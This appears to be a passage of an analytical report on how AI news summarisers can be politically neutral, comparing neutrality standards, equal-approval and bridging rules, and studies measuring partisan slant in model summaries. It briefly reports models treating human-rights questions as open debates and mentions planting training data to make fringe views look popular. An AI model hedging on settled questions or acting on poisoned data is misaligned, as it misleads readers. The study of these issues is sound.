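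None of the five standards settles how important the protest was, because that depends partly on the reader. A tenant, a shopkeeper on the route and a reader in another city have good reasons to rank it differently. The developer can publish the tool's ranking rule, let readers change it, and check that a landlords' protest of the same size, with as many broken windows, would have received the same rank.

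### The death

At noon on Sunday, an AI news tool has a website's report that a protester has died and a hospital's statement that he went home with a broken wrist. By evening, the man has given a television interview, which shows that he is alive. If the tool follows a neutrality standard that ignores evidence, it will write the same sentence in the evening as it did at noon.

Equal space fails because it would give the false report as much room as the hospital's denial for as long as the website stood by its story. The compromise wording, "may have died", is worse because it leaves out the denial.

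Due weight works well by evening, when no reliable outlet supports the claim, but it is riskier at noon. If the website had been right, it would still have been the only source, as outlets with a scoop usually are, and a tool that ignored single-source claims would have missed a real death. Sanger makes a similar complaint about Wikipedia's treatment of the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. He writes that its editors at first banned mention of the theory or called it a conspiracy theory, though mainstream scientists were seriously discussing it by 2021.

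Attribution has a different weakness. The sentence "A website reported a death, which the hospital denies" is still true after the man appears on television, but by then it misleads. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman described this problem in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), which draws on observation of newspaper journalists at work. If a senator says that the United States has fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles, a reporter who can't check the claim before the deadline can still truthfully write that the senator said it, and add a denial from the defence secretary.

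Tuchman called objectivity a ritual because, she argued, routines of this kind protect journalists from critics and libel suits whether or not they help the reader find out who is right. AI developers have a similar incentive, since a tool that only repeats what others said is easier to defend. Forum AI complains that some models put so much emphasis on offering all sides that they risk leaving users with no clear idea of what is going on.

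At noon the tool should attribute both claims, and by evening it should say the report was false and point to the interview. Ofcom's guidance supports this, since it does not always require broadcasters to present a view inconsistent with established fact. It is harder to say whether the summary should mention the false report at all. Readers who have already seen the report need the correction, but other readers may first learn of the report from the correction.

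### False balance

If the tool kept giving the website and the hospital equal space, that would be false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. The best-known study of the problem is Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004). It sampled 636 articles about global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal, and recorded how each treated the human contribution to warming.

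About 53% of the newspaper articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to global warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it. Another 35% covered both but stressed the human role. About 6% presented only the human role, and another 6% stressed doubts about it. Over the same years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, became increasingly confident that people were warming the planet. The newspapers had followed a common rule of fair reporting and so misreported the state of the science.

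The study measured articles, not readers, so it cannot show how many people the coverage misled. Equal attention was also easier to defend in 1990 than in 2002, because the evidence grew stronger in between. But broadcasters made the same mistake as late as 2014, when the BBC's Today programme put Lord Lawson, a former British finance minister, in discussion with an eminent climate scientist. A listener complained that this made their views seem equally well supported. The BBC accepted that it should have made clear that Lawson held a minority view, as the European Audiovisual Observatory recounts.

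Later research suggests that newspapers have largely corrected false balance in their climate coverage. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in five English-speaking countries and found that about 90% accurately represented the human role in climate change. Several conservative papers did significantly worse than the rest.

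*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians with 386 climate scientists. The contrarians appeared in 49% more media articles overall, but in only 1% more in mainstream outlets. Some of those articles will have been critical of the contrarians, but an AI tool that measured support by counting mentions across the web could still bring back the false balance that newspapers had mostly abandoned.

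### Whether the cause is just

The dispute about the rent freeze mixes facts with values. Economists can study whether a freeze would lead landlords to let fewer flats, and a tool can report what they found. But whether a tenant's security matters more than an owner's freedom to set the price is a question about values, and for that question the tool's own verdict is the least suitable of the five standards. The midpoint is little better, because a compromise such as a partial freeze is itself a political position.

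Due weight is also hard to apply because it is unclear what would count as a reliable source on justice. Sanger argues that people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable and which views are significant, so a policy that relies on those words will favour whoever defines them. He says Wikipedia's definitions favour an establishment that is "globalist, academic, secular, and progressive". He would return to the 2002 wording, under which articles were to represent all sides fairly without implying that any of them was correct.

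This rule is reasonable for the rent freeze but poor for the death, because a summary couldn't imply that the man was alive for as long as the website disagreed. Sanger also accepts that an encyclopedia can't include everybody, since "there are many cranks in the world", so someone would still have to decide which views to leave out under the older rule. Even the original statement of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy aimed for writing agreeable to "essentially rational people", not to every ideologue.

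Equal space is more useful for values than for facts, but the tool must first decide which sides to include. Stray suggests including positions "held by many people" or perhaps "consequential to many people". These tests can give different results. Landlords' views might fail the first test if few people in the city own rented property, but pass the second if landlords' decisions affect many people. If five sides have to share 40 words of a summary, each gets eight, which is too few to explain anything.

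The best approach is probably to present the strongest argument for each major position with equal care, though not necessarily at equal length, and to attribute it to someone who holds that position. One way to check this is to ask people on each side whether the text fairly includes their view, a standard known as equal approval.

Even on questions of value, a tool need not be neutral about everything. Under the *Broadcasting Act 1990*, an earlier British law, due impartiality did not require "detachment from fundamental democratic principles". If a councillor proposed that only property owners should vote on the freeze, a summary could report the proposal without treating equal voting rights as an open question.

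### When does a question count as contested?

A tool that gives a verdict on the death but not on the rent freeze treats the first question as settled and the second as contested. Teachers face the same choice. They can teach a view as correct, which philosophers of education call directive teaching, or present several views and stay neutral. These philosophers have proposed several tests for choosing between the two.

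The philosopher Charles Bailey put forward the simplest test of whether an issue is controversial in 1971: whether a number of people disagree about it. An AI tool could easily apply this test with a web search. The Philosophy of Education Society of Great Britain's *Reading Task Controversial Issue* (2026) explains that Michael Hand, who has written the most prominent recent defence of a stricter test, rejects Bailey's because "it lets in too much". For example, some people deny that the earth is round, but no good teacher would be neutral about it.

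In *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, Bertucio (2016) mentions a 2014 school assignment that asked Californian 13- and 14-year-olds to examine whether the Holocaust had happened. Bailey's test would allow this, because Holocaust deniers exist. AI tools can make the same kind of mistake if they produce opposing views automatically, as the Los Angeles Times's tool did for a column about the Ku Klux Klan.

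Bailey's test also gives people a reason to manufacture disagreement. The website could keep the death "contested" just by refusing to retract its story. Hand adds that a teacher who is neutral whenever people disagree will teach pupils that "consensus, rather than evidence or argument, is the proper warrant for belief".

By Hand's own test, which he takes from the philosopher Robert Dearden, a question is controversial only if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable. On this test, whether the man died is settled as soon as he appears on television, regardless of what the website reports, but whether a rent freeze is just remains open.

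The drawback is that somebody has to judge what is reasonable. Dearden asked what should happen when one serious person thinks a matter is known and another thinks it is controversial. Should they vote, call in experts, or leave it to whoever can enforce a decision? The philosopher David Archard argued that sincere and careful people may never agree on which reasons are good. Hand replied that conscientious people do reach rational agreement on important questions in most areas of life. Bertucio doubts this is true of abortion, euthanasia or torture. He argues that without shared moral standards Hand's test becomes the same as Bailey's, because the majority of educators, or the loudest, will decide what counts as reasonable.

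Bertucio cites a study by Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy in which several American teachers said that the validity of same-sex marriage should be taught as a closed question. Petrovic (2016) writes in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy* that Hand argues there are no reasonable arguments against homosexuality. Petrovic agrees that the question is settled but thinks Hand still needs to explain where the standards of reason come from and why they should apply everywhere.

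Other philosophers have proposed changes to Hand's test. *When to Teach for Belief* (Tillson, 2017) defends the test for "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's main arguments. *The Controversy Over Controversies* (Warnick and Smith, 2014) argues that the test's defenders oversimplify, and it asks for more flexibility. *Revisited* (Hand, 2025) surveys the objections and continues to defend the test.

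Bertucio's objection is much stronger for moral questions than for factual ones. Landlords and tenants can use the same methods to find out whether a man is alive, and a tool can show its readers the interview. But when someone declares a moral view unreasonable, it is hard to separate their standards of reason from their politics. An AI company that does this also has far more influence than a teacher, because pupils will have other teachers and parents can challenge a teacher's decisions.

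Petrovic defends a political test, under which a question is controversial when the public values of a liberal democracy do not imply an answer to it. Under this test, the right to protest peacefully would be settled, while the rent freeze would remain controversial. The test does not help with disagreements over the size of the crowd. A company that sells one product in many countries would also have to decide whose public values to use.

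Ofcom combines several tests for whether an issue is controversial. Its code defines controversial issues as those on which politicians, industry or the media "are in debate", but its guidance also allows broadcasters to consider whether a matter has been "scientifically established" and whether established political parties or significant scientific institutions appear to challenge it. Ofcom gives the scientific principles behind human-caused global warming as an example of a broadly settled issue. This approach is more practical than asking every editor to define reason, but it allows a political party to make a settled question look less settled by disputing it.

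A tool can avoid some of these difficulties by reporting who disagrees with whom. The philosopher Emily Robertson, whose work the U.S. Intellectual History Blog discusses, distinguishes disputes among experts from disputes between experts and a large part of the public. If nearly all climate scientists agree and many voters disagree with them, the tool can report both facts without implying that the evidence is evenly divided.

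For factual questions, then, Hand's test is better, provided the tool shows the evidence it relies on. For questions of value, it is safer to ask first whether substantial numbers of people disagree, and to make exceptions only for basic democratic principles. Both rules will sometimes give the wrong answer. When it is unclear whether a question is settled, the tool should attribute the competing claims and describe how strong the evidence is for each.

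### Writing the summary

By Sunday evening, a tool that chose its standard to suit each disagreement might produce this:

"Thousands of tenants marched to city hall on Saturday to demand a rent freeze. Police estimated the crowd at 4,000, while organisers estimated it at 12,000. About 30 people broke shop windows. A website falsely reported that a protester had died, and he has since given an interview. Tenants' groups say a freeze would stop families losing their homes. Landlords say it would be unfair to owners and lead to fewer flats for rent."

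The summary can attribute claims about the crowd and the rent freeze to their sources, describe what happened instead of using the disputed label, and judge the evidence to decide what to say about the death. But a shopkeeper could fairly object that the broken windows come third, and a builder that the summary includes only two sides, and no standard shows that either of them is wrong.

The right answer also changes if the reader asks for a summary of one article. The tool should report that the paper called the protest a riot, because changing the word to "march" would misrepresent the paper. The website's story about the death is harder to summarise. The summary has to include the claim, since it is the whole point of the article, but a reader who sees nothing else will believe that a man has died. The tool should therefore add, clearly marked as its own note, that the man is alive.

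## Proposals that turn neutrality into a rule a machine can follow

An editor can pick a different standard for each disagreement in a news story, but not for every disagreement in the thousands of summaries an AI tool writes a day. The developer needs a rule that software can apply, or at least one that a tester can check. Some researchers have written rules about what a tool may produce, while others would let readers on each side judge the result.

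### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues, who think true neutrality is impossible, propose eight ways to approximate it. Refusal, avoidance, reasonable pluralism and output transparency apply to a single answer. Uniform neutrality, reflective neutrality and system transparency apply to everything one system produces, and neutrality through diversity applies to all the systems in use. The table puts each formal definition into words and applies it to the invented example of a tenants' march for a rent freeze.

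| Approximation | Definition | What a reader would get | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The output is empty | "I can't summarise this story" | The reader learns nothing |
| Avoidance | The output differs in meaning from a direct answer by more than a set amount | The city's current rent rules, with nothing on the dispute | Readers get frustrated, and the choice of facts can still hint at a view |
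| Reasonable pluralism | The output contains every reasonable viewpoint | The arguments for a freeze, against it and for other housing policies | Long answers, a risk of false balance, and arguments about what is "reasonable" |
| Output transparency | The output may favour a side but comes with a description of its bias | A summary marked "written from the tenants' point of view" | The slant can still influence people who read the label |
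| Uniform neutrality | The output stays about the same when details of the user or topic change | The same summary for a tenant and a landlord | No tailoring to what a reader needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Each user gets a system whose bias matches their own | A pro-freeze summary for a supporter, an anti-freeze one for an opponent | People see fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The system may be biased but comes with a description of its bias | A page in the app that shows which way its summaries lean | Readers have to find the page and allow for the bias themselves |
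| Neutrality through diversity | Different systems' answers vary by more than a set amount | A choice of rival apps | Contradictory answers and more work for readers |

A developer can't adopt all eight approximations. If two readers disagree about the rent freeze, the tool must give them the same summary under uniform neutrality and different ones under reflective neutrality. Fisher and colleagues compare the eight on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (the user's control over what information they get). Uniform neutrality does best, with credit for four of the five. Each approximation gets credit for either safety or user agency but not both, so a developer has to decide how far to trust readers with one-sided material.

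One proposal is to choose an approximation of neutrality that suits the question. A tool asked "Where can I vote?" need only answer plainly, while one asked about gun control should present the main viewpoints. "Who is the best president?" has too many defensible answers for a balanced overview, so the tool might give partial information or avoid the question.

Some of the definitions are too loose to use. Avoidance sets a minimum distance from a direct answer but no maximum, so a completely irrelevant answer would qualify. Neutrality through diversity requires answers to vary, but a market with one moderately left-wing app and one very left-wing app might meet that requirement. Uniform neutrality is the easiest to test. For example, *Clash of Languages*, a 2026 study, reports that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. But a tool that gave everyone the same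 pro-landlord summary would pass, and Fisher and colleagues note that uniform answers may still be biased.

For system transparency, they propose a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on several scales, such as economic and social policy, with separate versions for different countries. They also note that if the law required such labels, the ruling party could abuse them by demanding a score for how much each model supports its leader.

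### How ten models behaved

Fisher and colleagues also tested ten models released in 2024 and early 2025. They decided which response each type of question called for, and had GPT-4o classify the models' responses.

One proposal is that a model should give several viewpoints when asked about political opinions. GPT-4o did so in 99.3% of its answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 98.0%, Llama 3.3 in 91.9% and DeepSeek's R1 in 69.1%. R1 took a side without disclosing it in another 20.8% of its answers.

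The models did worse when the researchers wanted something other than several viewpoints. Questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights called for a direct answer, which GPT-4o gave 64.6% of the time and Claude only 8.3%. Claude offered several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases, as if the rights were open to debate. The researchers also asked leading questions about 17 conspiracy theories, such as how much longer "they" could keep something secret. They thought the models should refuse to answer these, but none of the ten ever did. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints for 82.4% of the theories, as often as when the questions were sincere. A model that has learned to give both sides may therefore do so where it shouldn't.

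Both the sample size and the grading make these numbers less reliable. The researchers wrote 3,000 opinion prompts but, judging by the percentages, graded only about 149 answers per model. Two people checked 15 answers of each type and agreed with GPT-4o's classification 75% of the time on average, but only 50% on the rights questions. Claude's poor result on those questions may therefore partly reflect bad grading.

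Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same team, concludes that open-source models were more biased overall than closed ones. R1 accounts for much of that difference. OLMo-2, also open, took a side in 2.0% of its opinion answers, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's closed GPT-4o Mini. All these models are now old, and the test did not include summarising news.

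### Several views in one answer

News tools will probably need reasonable pluralism more often than the other approximations. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model covers the whole range of reasonable views in one answer. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable. A steerable model can answer from a particular perspective when the user asks for it. A distributional model varies its answers from one occasion to the next, in proportion to the views of some population. If 60% of a city supported the rent freeze, 60% of the model's answers would support it too.

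Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, but it suits news poorly because most readers see only one summary of a story. Steerability helps a reader who asks how landlords see the march. Overton pluralism is the natural choice for a default summary.

Even so, a summary can include every view and still be unfair, for instance by giving the tenants their best argument and the landlords their worst. Stray and colleagues discuss an existing measure, OvertonScore, which rises whenever a model adds another perspective. Readers may not like every addition, since each one makes the text longer and may annoy people who reject that view.

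### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes that the developer produce several possible answers to a contested question and survey people on each side. The developer would ask them "does it fairly represent your view, among others?" rather than whether it is the answer they want. A landlord could dislike a summary of the march and still say yes, because it states the landlords' case properly. In Stray's research plan, *Politically Neutral AI* (2025), people instead agree or disagree with the statement "this answer includes a fair representation of your view". The best answer is the one that all sides approve of at the same rate, with that rate as high as possible. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

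No developer could run a survey for every news story. But Stray thinks that with enough survey data, a developer could train a model to predict what each side would say, and then use those predictions to choose between drafts.

Suppose a tool writes three summaries of the march. These invented figures show what percentage of people on the left and right say each one fairly includes their view:

| Summary | Left | Right | Gap | Lower score |
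|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 25 | 55 | 25 |
| B | 48 | 46 | 2 | 46 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Under strict equality, C wins as the only summary with no gap between the two sides' scores. That would be an odd choice, since B is much more popular with both sides. B wins if the rule is to make the lower score as high as possible, which fits Stray's aim better. Stray wants equal approval to be as high as possible and points out that it is easy to write answers that neither side likes.

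Stray and colleagues later gave the rule a precise form that also picks B. They first discard any answer if another one does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The remaining answers make up the Pareto frontier, and they choose the one with the smallest gap. C is discarded because B does better with both sides, and B is chosen over A because its gap is 2 points and A's is 55.

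### Adding a third side

Now suppose the survey adds a third group, people who want the city to build more flats and think the argument about a freeze misses the point. In this group, 10% say that B fairly includes their view and 28% say that C does. C now wins because its lowest score is 28%, while B's is 10% and A's can't be higher than 25%. C also wins under the Pareto rule, because B no longer beats it with every group and C's gap is only 2 points.

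Nobody changed their mind, and nobody rewrote a summary. The winner changed only because the survey counted another group as a side.

The new group doesn't have to be large. If it makes up 5% of readers, and the left and right are equally numerous, about 45% of all readers approve of B and 30% approve of C. The rule therefore reduces overall approval by a third to accommodate 5% of readers.

Whoever lists the sides can decide the outcome. A company that wanted a blander summary could add a group that dislikes the frank one. Stray calls choosing the groups perhaps the most challenging part of the proposal, and thinks a tester might be able to consider only three to five. Lena Slachmuijlder, a peacebuilding adviser, argues in Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* that users need a way to challenge what the AI produces. Users can't challenge the list of sides without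 knowing what is on it, so a developer who uses this rule should publish the list and say whether adding another plausible group would change the result.

### What people approved of

Stray and colleagues tested maximum equal approval on 20 American policy issues. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were ordinary answers from different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that combined shorter versions of those two. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

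The balanced answers scored 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal side, a little below "agree" (0.75). They were the maximum equal approval answer on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer was on more than 15%. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

Grok's ordinary answers were a real example of summary C. The two sides rated them almost equally, at 0.60 and 0.61, so a test that measured only the gap between the sides would have rated Grok very highly. But the answers were on the Pareto frontier for only one of the 20 issues. On the other 19, another type of answer did better with one side and at least as well with the other.

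The scores come from the statement "I approve of this AI response", which differs from the question Stray first proposed. Participants also rated whether the answer was fair and whether it included their view, and the ratings were closely correlated. But when people got a balanced answer instead of one that took their side, average approval fell by 0.06 on the scale, while agreement that the answer was fair barely changed. People seem able to recognise a fair answer even when they would have preferred a partisan one, which is a good reason to return to Stray's original question.

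It is encouraging that such a simple recipe did so well, but the study tested answers of about 150 words to questions about values, all from one country. A news summary also has to follow its sources. The research plan called for including factual questions and training a model to write maximum equal approval answers, but the published study did neither.

### Community Notes

The social network X, formerly Twitter, already uses a related rule on a large scale. Its users can write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach researchers call bridging. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the method under the system's original name.

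Nobody tells the software who is on which side. It works this out from past ratings, by fitting a formula to them:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient a particular rater is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints with zero in the middle. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive and the formula predicts a better rating. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for everything else, and it is used as the note's score. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if it scores at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it scores −0.08 or less. Notes that score in between need more ratings.

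Suppose 90 raters on the left (fᵤ = −1) call a note helpful (1) and 10 on the right (fᵤ = +1) call it unhelpful (0). Let μ be 0.2 and iᵤ be 0 for everyone. The formula reproduces all 100 ratings if the note has a viewpoint of −0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.3, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. Its helpfulness is below 0.40, so the note stays hidden even though 90% of raters called it helpful. An earlier version of the system would have passed it, because it required only that 84% of ratings be helpful. If both groups had called the note helpful, its viewpoint would be 0 and its helpfulness 0.8, and X would show it.

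The real calculation is stricter because it pulls the values toward zero, five times as hard for helpfulness as for viewpoint. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that this is like starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. The software repeats the whole calculation every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

X's model infers the sides from data, but its designers still helped define them by deciding that there would be only one line. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with two lines. One matched left and right, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

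Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. They acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may just have been less helpful. But a model with one line cannot record that people at one end of the second line liked these notes. It also cannot credit a note for appealing both to people who trust institutions and to people who don't, if all of them have the same politics.

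A summariser also couldn't copy the rule exactly, because X publishes only about 11% of notes. Leaving the rest hidden is reasonable for a system that adds corrections to posts, but a news tool that skipped nine stories out of ten would be useless. A summariser could use bridging scores to choose the best of several drafts, if it had another rule for stories where no draft scored well.

### People who game the rule

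People who know how a rule works can lie to change its result. Suppose the tool has a fourth summary of the march, D, which 40% of the left and 75% of the right say is fair to them. In an honest survey of those two sides, B's lower score, 46%, is still the highest. But if enough people on the right pretend that B leaves out their view, its score with them might drop to 35%, and D would win. This lie would fail under the Pareto rule, because B's gap would be only 13 points, compared with 35 for D.

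Such a campaign would be hard to organise in a random survey, because nobody knows in advance who will take part. Stray and colleagues also assigned issues and answers at random and didn't say which model wrote each answer. Community Notes is more vulnerable, because contributors can choose which notes to rate. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that lost its "helpful" status after someone asked the 160,000 subscribers of a Telegram channel to vote it down. In a simulation that Andreou and Sirivianos cite, small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

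Stray worries more about the list of sides. Someone could plant text in a model's training data to make a fringe position look popular, and the tool might then treat it as a side.

### Small minorities

Once a small group counts as a side, equal approval gives it as much influence as a large one. Stray and colleagues see this as an advantage, because minorities often have less power and the rule partly makes up for that.

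They also consider the opposite objection, from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and others, that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality. They reply that people often disagree about which side is the powerful one, and that openly favouring either side would drive the other away from a source both could have shared. They accept that unequal weights might sometimes be better.

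None of this helps a group that isn't on the list. Stray and colleagues suggest a statistical method that picks the sides from opinion data and guarantees representation to any like-minded group above a certain size. With five sides, the group has to be at least a fifth of the population. Guaranteeing representation to a group of 5% would take 20 sides, far more than Stray thinks anyone could test, so somebody would still have to speak up for small minorities.

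### A side that is wrong about the facts

The rule is weakest when one side believes something false. Suppose many people on one side believe a report that a protester died, although he has since appeared on television. A summary that calls the report false might get 20% approval from that side and 90% from the other. A summary that calls the death "disputed" might get 45% and 50%. Both versions of the rule would select "disputed", so people who believe the false report could block the correction.

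Stray and colleagues studied questions of value rather than fact, but they consider the objection that an answer can win approval without being true. They suspect that most factual disputes are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. They also expect people to object to misleading arguments, which would favour accurate answers, though they say this still needs testing. Stray thinks a tool should give a user who believes the earth is flat the best arguments for that view, in the hope that the user will find the case for a round earth more convincing.

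There is some evidence that agreement across camps can go together with accuracy. Wojcik and colleagues found that notes selected by the bridging method improved randomly chosen Twitter users' understanding of misleading posts. But those notes had already won over raters with different viewpoints, so the study offers little evidence about corrections that one side refuses to accept. It would be safer for a news tool to check the facts first and use approval across camps only to decide how to present what is still in dispute.

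### When hardly anyone approves

On some questions, even the best answer may be unpopular. Stray guesses that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20% of each side, partly because people with strong views tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them. Stray would still use that answer, arguing that both sides deserve equal respect even if they dislike the result.

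That is a reasonable defence of the answer's fairness, but Stray and colleagues say the purpose of neutrality is to keep both sides' trust, and an answer that 80% of each side rejects won't do that. The problem never arose in their own study, but the study didn't include Gaza or any other foreign war. One solution would be to require a minimum level of approval from every side, say 40%. If no draft reached it, the tool could show a short passage from each side's own coverage instead of a single account, with a note explaining why.

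## Laboratory tests of political slant in AI summaries

Maximum equal approval depends on what people on each side think of an answer. Laboratory tests of news summaries mostly rely on software instead, because they can involve hundreds of thousands of summaries, too many for people to read. Researchers choose the articles, collect a model's summaries and score them with a second program. Each score depends on a standard of neutrality, which researchers do not always state.

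### Which party is the default summary closer to?

One way to look for slant is to ask a model for openly partisan summaries and see which of them its ordinary summary resembles more. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) used this method on 20,344 articles, found through Google News, about abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights in the US. Four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Google's PaLM 2) each summarised every article three times, once with a pro-Democratic slant, once with a pro-Republican slant and once with no political instruction, for a total of about 244,000 summaries.

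The researchers then trained two kinds of classifier. One learned to tell default summaries from pro-Democratic ones, and the other learned to tell default summaries from pro-Republican ones. If a classifier keeps confusing two sets of summaries, the sets must be similar. The measure of lean is the difference between the two accuracies:

lean = accuracy (Democratic vs default) − accuracy (Republican vs default)

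Suppose the first classifier is right 55% of the time and the second 60%. The lean is then −5 points, which means the default summaries are closer to the Democratic ones.

The average lean was −2.8 points, and 18 of the 20 combinations of model and issue had a negative, or Democratic, lean. The largest lean was −9.5 points, for PaLM 2 on guns. LLaMA averaged −4.9, but Vicuna averaged almost zero and leaned slightly Republican on guns and healthcare. In a short version for a 2025 conference, Vijay and colleagues describe the Democratic lean as consistent across all topics and models, but Vicuna's results don't fit that description.

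One example is a story about hoax calls reporting shootings at schools in New Mexico. The default summary added that the incidents "highlight the urgent need for gun control" and continued in nearly the same words as the pro-Democratic version. If the article did not make that argument, the model slanted the story by any standard.

The average effect is arguably small. When tested on summaries from the same model that produced their training data, classifiers told Democratic summaries from default ones with an average accuracy of 55.5%, and Republican summaries from default ones with 58.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The default summaries were therefore hard to tell from either partisan set, perhaps because the models barely followed the partisan instructions.

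A more serious objection is that the measure doesn't account for what the articles said. If most of them favoured gun control, faithful summaries would resemble the Democratic versions and the model would appear biased. Vijay and colleagues say they used various outlets to get a balance of views, but they don't score the articles. The measure assumes a midpoint standard, on which a neutral summary is equally far from both parties' positions. The model also writes the versions of those positions that its summaries are compared with. A model that wrote a crude caricature of Republican opinion would score as Democratic, because its ordinary summaries would be nothing like the caricature.

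Length could also have given the classifiers a clue. LLaMA's default summaries averaged 155 words, closer to its Democratic ones (164) than its Republican ones (169). But length can't explain the whole result, because PaLM 2's default summaries were closer in length to its Republican ones and still scored as Democratic.

Vijay and colleagues also warn that different models use the same partisan vocabulary. They report an average overlap of 55% for Democratic terms and 52% for Republican ones, but these averages include each model's overlap with itself, which is always 100%. The overlap between different models was 41% for Democratic terms and 37% for Republican ones, so rival summarisers might differ somewhat more than the reported averages suggest.

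Changing a name in an article is a cleaner test of whether a model treats two sides by the same rules. *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (Zhou and Tan, 2023) describes an experiment that replaced Trump with Biden, and Biden with Trump, in news articles from 2020 and 2021. Summaries that the models wrote in their own words tended to be longer for Trump. The articles' slant can't explain the difference, since only the name changed. However, changing the name can produce an implausible story, such as one in which Biden refuses to concede the 2020 election, and the summary may be affected by that implausibility instead of by the politician.

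### Five measures for several outlets

A tool that merges several outlets' reports has to divide a summary between them. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested this with FairNews, a collection of 742 American articles about 181 events. Each event has at least one article from a left, a centre and a right-leaning outlet, according to AllSides' outlet ratings. The researchers asked 13 open models from three families (Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5) to combine the articles about each event into one summary. They scored the results on five measures, each with its own standard of neutrality:

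| Measure | How it works | Standard it assumes | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutralisation | Share of sentences that a classifier rates as neutral in tone | A neutral summary uses unemotional language | 36% to 53% (higher is better) |
| Equal Fairness | A classifier labels each sentence left, centre or right. The score is the gap between the largest and smallest shares | Equal space | 0.48 to 0.61 (lower is better) |
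| Ratio Fairness | Distance between the summary's mix of left, centre and right and the mix of outlets | Space in proportion to the sources | 0.41 to 0.59 (lower is better) |
| Entity Coverage | Share of the people, organisations and places in the articles that the summary mentions | Completeness | 7% to 10% (higher is better) |
| Entity Sentiment Similarity | Difference between the articles' and the summary's attitudes to two frequently mentioned names | Source fidelity | 0.28 to 0.34 (lower is better) |

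No summary can score perfectly on both Ratio Fairness and Equal Fairness when its source outlets are unevenly split between left, centre and right. Suppose two of four articles come from left-leaning outlets, one from the centre and one from the right. Ratio Fairness uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of text that would have to change category to match the sources, multiplied by how far it would have to move. Left to centre counts as one step and left to right as two. A summary that is half left, a quarter centre and a quarter right matches the sources, so its Ratio Fairness distance is 0, but its Equal Fairness gap is 0.25. A summary split equally between the three categories has an Equal Fairness gap of 0, but its Ratio Fairness distance is 1/12 + 2/12 = 0.25, because it differs from the sources by a twelfth of the text moved from left to centre and another twelfth moved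 from left to right.

A neutral tone can make a summary less faithful to its source in the same way. In one of the articles, Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani complained about the jailing of Paul Manafort, who had run Trump's 2016 campaign: "You put a guy in jail if he's trying to kill witnesses". A model's summary reported only that Giuliani thought Manafort's actions were not severe enough for prison. The share of neutral sentences rose from 38% in the articles to 44% in that summary, but the summary didn't convey how angry Giuliani was.

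### Why bigger models were not fairer

In the FairNews test, larger models did not always have smaller gaps between left, centre and right. The largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had the widest gap of all 13 models, at 0.61. The smallest Llama, with 1 billion, had a gap of 0.57. Among the Gemma models, the 12-billion version had a much smaller gap (0.48) than the 27-billion one (0.58).

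A model can improve on one measure by getting worse on another. The largest Qwen model had the highest share of neutral sentences and the second-smallest gap, but it was the furthest from the sources' proportions. Gemma 12B had the smallest gap but was the second furthest from those proportions. Huang and colleagues think such trade-offs may be inherent. The experiment does not show why the models differ.

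Huang and colleagues recommend medium-sized models because these had the best overall results after all five measures were put on the same scale. That is reasonable if the five measures matter equally. A developer who cared mostly about proportion would pick Gemma 4B over the recommended Gemma 12B, because it had the smaller distance (0.41 compared with 0.54).

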